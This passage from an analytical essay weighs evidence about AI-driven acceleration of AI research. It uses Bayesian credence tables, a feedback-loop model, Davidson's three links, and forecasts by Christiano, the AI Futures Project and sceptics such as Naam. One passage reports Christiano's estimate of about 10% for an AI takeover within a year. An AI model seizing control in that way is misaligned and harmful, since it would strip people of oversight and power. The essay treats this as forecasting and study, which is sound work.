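| G | 33% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.2 | 33% |
| F | 33% | 0.7 | 44% | 0.4 | 58% |
| D | 33% | 0.1 | 6% | 0.4 | 8% |

Each new credence is the old one multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that scenario, rescaled so that the three add up to 100%. After 2025, for example, the credence in G is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1) = 50%.

Smooth progress lowers the combined probability of the two fast hypotheses, D and F, from 67% to 50%, so people who think that continuity favours a gradual takeoff are partly right. But only D becomes less likely. F becomes more likely, because the probability D loses is split between F and G. The odds of G to F move only from 1:1 to 8:7, so someone who had ruled out D from the start would go from 50% to 53% for G.

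Applying the factor of 8/7 again for every smooth year would be a mistake, because the years are not independent observations. Progress was smooth in all of them for much the same reason: people were doing the research. Ten applications would wrongly make G almost four times as likely as F. For D, each year does count separately, because the leap could have come in any of them.

The acceleration of 2026 separates G from F much better. It shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2, towards F.

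### Which inputs matter?

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the credences after both pieces of evidence.

| Change to the example | G | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 58% | 8% |
| Smooth progress has probability 0.3 under D | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| Smooth progress has probability 0.5 under F | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Acceleration has probability 0.1 under G | 20% | 70% | 10% |
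| Acceleration has probability 0.4 under G | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Starting credences of 60% G, 30% F, 10% D | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Starting credences of 20% G, 60% F, 20% D | 15% | 81% | 4% |

Tripling the probability of smooth progress under D leaves the odds between F and G at 7:4. The starting credences make the largest difference, followed by how surprising the acceleration would be if G were true. If people who expect a gradual takeoff had predicted such an acceleration as confidently as everyone else, it would not be evidence against their view.

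Some gradualists did predict the acceleration. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff in which AI doubles the pace of AI research well before the end (strong feedback), while other gradualists expected AI to have little effect on the pace (weak feedback). Suppose each view makes up half of G's 50% after 2025, and the acceleration had a probability of 0.35 under strong feedback and 0.05 under weak feedback. The average is still 0.2, so G still falls to 33%. But the strong-feedback view rises from 25% to 29%, while the weak-feedback view falls from 25% to 4%. The acceleration is therefore much stronger evidence against weak feedback than against a gradual takeoff.

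The example also treats it as certain that AI caused the acceleration, though METR is unsure how much AI contributed. Someone who is 70% sure that a substantial AI-driven acceleration happened should take a weighted average of the results with and without it, which gives 40% for G, 52% for F and 7% for D. Someone who is 30% sure should not change their credences, because 30% was the example's prior probability for such an acceleration.

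### What a speedup implies about the feedback loop

A yes-or-no observation leaves out how large the acceleration was. In the toy model, progress settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times its pace without feedback, so a measured speedup implies

*k* = 1 − 1/speedup

The table applies this to METR's central estimate of 1.9 and to 1.3 and 3, values that would not have surprised its staff. The last two columns divide the loop gain *k* by a guess at *f*, the effect of better AI on research effort. This gives the gain under full automation, when *f* is about 1, if the returns to research stayed the same.

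| Speedup | Loop gain today | Gain under full automation if *f* is now 0.6 | Gain under full automation if *f* is now 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Today's values for the gain are all below 1, but that is only weak evidence against an explosion while people still do part of the work. For a given speedup, an explosion is more likely if AI still contributes little, because full automation would then add more. In this model, the gain eventually passes 1 whenever today's *f* is smaller than today's *k*.

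Nobody knows *f* well enough to use this test. The July estimate by Cunningham and colleagues corresponds to an *f* of about 0.6, but it depends on engineers' reports of their own uplift. If *f* is 0.4, a speedup of 1.9 implies a gain of 1.2 under full automation, instead of the 0.8 implied by an *f* of 0.6.

The loop gain is also uncertain. If AI caused only 80% of the increase, the speedup due to AI is 1.7 and *k* falls to 0.42. But the toy model describes only software, and if AI has made software progress 2.4 times as fast, as in one row of the earlier uplift table, *k* is nearly 0.6. If growth has not yet settled, *k* is higher still. The gain also leaves out how long each cycle of the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats as crucial.

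### Davidson's three links

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, avoids reducing the evidence to one number. He separates two conclusions that people often draw together from METR's findings: that AI will fully automate AI research soon, and that progress will keep accelerating once it has. He makes a strong update towards the first, because AI is already speeding up research much more than he had expected and is also improving faster. On the second he makes only a moderate update. To get there, he divides the feedback loop into three links:

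more capable AI → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable AI

The first link is how much extra labour a company gets from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting both the quality and the quantity of work. METR found that labour grew very quickly while the index rose by about as much as it previously had in two years. Davidson would have expected so much extra labour to require a much larger rise, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to.

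A compute bottleneck would appear at the second link. The doubling at Anthropic came without faster growth in training compute. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute accelerates too. But he had always found a milder view more plausible, that compute limits progress to several times today's pace. A doubling doesn't test that view, or how much progress depends on ever larger training runs, so he thinks this link is only slightly stronger than before.

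A doubling of research effort can reveal little about a later ceiling. Suppose, as in the earlier table on the elasticity of substitution, σ, that labour and compute start with equal weight and compute stays fixed. With no ceiling (σ = 1), a company needs 4 times the labour to double its research effort. If σ is 0.7, research effort can never exceed 5 times its starting level, yet doubling it takes only 5.4 times the labour. Estimates of uplift are far too rough to distinguish a 4-fold increase in labour from a 5.4-fold one.

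The third link is how much progress each unit of research effort brings. Davidson infers that progress had also become somewhat easier, because AI probably did not cause all of the acceleration. He gave reinforcement learning as an example in the first version of the post, published six days earlier. He now thinks this link is a little stronger, though one productive new method may not be followed by another.

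Anyone who doubts the first link has more reason to strengthen the third. If progress doubled and AI contributed little, each unit of human research must have brought more progress. The first version of the post allowed no exception to this, but the later version adds that no link needs to change if hiring or compute for experiments also sped up significantly. This exception matters because Tadepalli attributes more than half of Anthropic's acceleration to other causes, mainly extra compute for research.

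The revision also weakened Davidson's conclusion about compute. At first he wrote that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, and he cited METR's failure to find any bottleneck ahead. He later wrote that the doubling "counts against" the most extreme view, and noted that METR isn't confident about future bottlenecks.

In the toy model, the first two links together make up *f*, the third is *r*, and the loop gain is their product. If the links had strengths of 1, 0.5 and 1.2, the gain would be 0.6, and making each link 10% stronger would raise it to about 0.8, so small updates on several links can add up. But if compute eventually made extra labour useless, the second link would fall to zero, and so would the gain, however strong the other two were. This is a good reason to update less about an explosion than about automation.

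The first link also calls for caution because a steep rise in labour per index point may show only that AI has been taking over tasks quickly, which can't continue once it does all of them. The steep rise makes an explosion more likely only if better AI keeps adding labour as steeply after automation is complete. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but could still go either way. He adds that full automation would make progress much faster even if it never accelerated further, and his first version put that speed-up at two to three times.

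### Forecasts with a deadline

Published forecasts usually give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, which combines when AI research will be automated with what will happen afterwards. Someone who gives a 50% probability to automation before 2029, and 40% to an explosion after it, arrives at 20% for an explosion by then. Someone who gives 25% to automation and 80% to an explosion after it also arrives at 20%, even though the two disagree sharply about what automation leads to.

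Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of returns to software research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared their views in late November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 in which AI surpasses every human expert at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Their odds therefore differ by a factor of at least 4. One more observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, like the acceleration in the example, would raise Erdil's probability only to 33%. But much of the gap is about timing, since Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

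The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on data up to the point where AI takes over the research. Two of the methods that Lifland and colleagues use extend a trend to estimate when AI researchers could replace a company's whole human research team. One extends the uplift that staff report, which gives mid-2028. The other extends the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation, which gives late 2027. Neither method accounts for automation speeding itself up, although the staff reports may be too optimistic.

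Data give much less support to the project's forecast of what happens after AI can replace the research team. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35 to 65% chance that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They published this on 10 November 2026, when AI could not yet replace the research team, so AI would have to reach that point and then go on to beat top experts in less than fourteen months. No existing trend covers the second step. The forecast for that step depends on a model of how automated research speeds itself up, and on the forecasters' judgement about the model's inputs.

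In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident in their forecasts. METR's report then implied a speedup that they had given a less than 4% chance. Suppose someone was 80% sure of their model in August and thought such a speedup had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. After the report, that person should be only about 44% sure of the model. The surprise is a reason to expect automation sooner, but also to rely less on the model's account of what comes afterwards.

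### Christiano's new forecast

Paul Christiano has long been known for expecting a gradual takeoff, but his latest forecast is close to those of people who expect a fast one. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but was speaking as a private citizen.

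Christiano's main short-term worry is that automating AI development rapidly increases both the quality and the quantity of research labour (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is the first of Davidson's links. Christiano also sees very little chance that a transition this quick would look smooth.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two recent developments influenced him: METR's finding about Anthropic, and hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. The mathematics shows that AI can do original work in a field where computers can check the answers. That makes early automation of research more likely, but it is only indirect evidence about the returns to research once it is automated. The step from these observations to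 a probability of one in three is mostly judgement.

The forecast also makes a gradual takeoff seem less likely by Christiano's own test, which requires the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, there would be little time for the four-year doubling to come first, unless the economy responded slowly.

These forecasts are not independent, because METR's report influenced the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Christiano. Someone who counted their three updates as separate observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise F in the example to 78% instead of 58%. People who had already accounted for the companies' statements should update even less. Mowshowitz thinks many of those who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already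 described a similar pace.

### The sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to be self-sustaining. He still expects progress to be incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

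On a scale where a self-sustaining loop has a gain of 1, Naam's figure implies that today's gain is between 0.1 and 0.2. In the toy model, progress would then be 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central estimate, published six weeks later, is well above this, but the low end of METR's range, 1.24, is just inside Naam's.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other arguments. Naam cites OpenAI data to argue that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. He also argues that improvements in AI speed up research by less and less, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Finally, he saw no sign of acceleration in September. This is still consistent with Google DeepMind's index, which has stayed steady, but no longer with METR's findings at Anthropic.

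The other premises are also based on data, but they don't establish that the loop will stay weak. If AI does only short stretches of the research, *f* is small, and today's gain would be small even with high returns. For example, if *r* is 1.5 and *f* is 0.1, *k* is 0.15, in the middle of Naam's range, but full automation would raise *k* to 1.5. To conclude that *k* will stay below 1, we also have to assume that automation will stop short of the hardest tasks or that returns will fall.

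Smith describes a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending, and their model suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But returns can be far above 1 even while research costs rise, as happened with computer chips.

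### Is AI research like mathematics?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI's success on checkable problems will carry over to research. Smith quotes Patel, who argues that it will because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI now excels, where persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields uncover many fairly easy advances. In fields where AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel expects the same in AI research, followed by much faster progress in algorithms.

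Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously. But they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with checkable answers, so good results may exaggerate how close AI is to doing research on its own. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

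Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an experiment in which agents had to answer research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Without seeing the papers, the agents designed and ran their own experiments, and the papers' human authors then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and didn't start again when an approach had plainly failed.

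These results are direct evidence that AI could not do open-ended research by itself in the summer of 2026. They make full automation look further away than the mathematics alone would suggest. But they do little to help distinguish G from F, because under both hypotheses agents might fail such a test until shortly before research is fully automated. AI can also speed up research a great deal without being able to write a good paper by itself, as METR found at Anthropic.

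Kapoor and colleagues rely more on prior beliefs when they predict that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They acknowledge that their research is "informed by our worldview and priors about AI progress". Their prediction is also about a different quantity from the one in the worked example. Even if hospitals, courts and factories took decades to change, an AI company's software could still go through an intelligence explosion in months.
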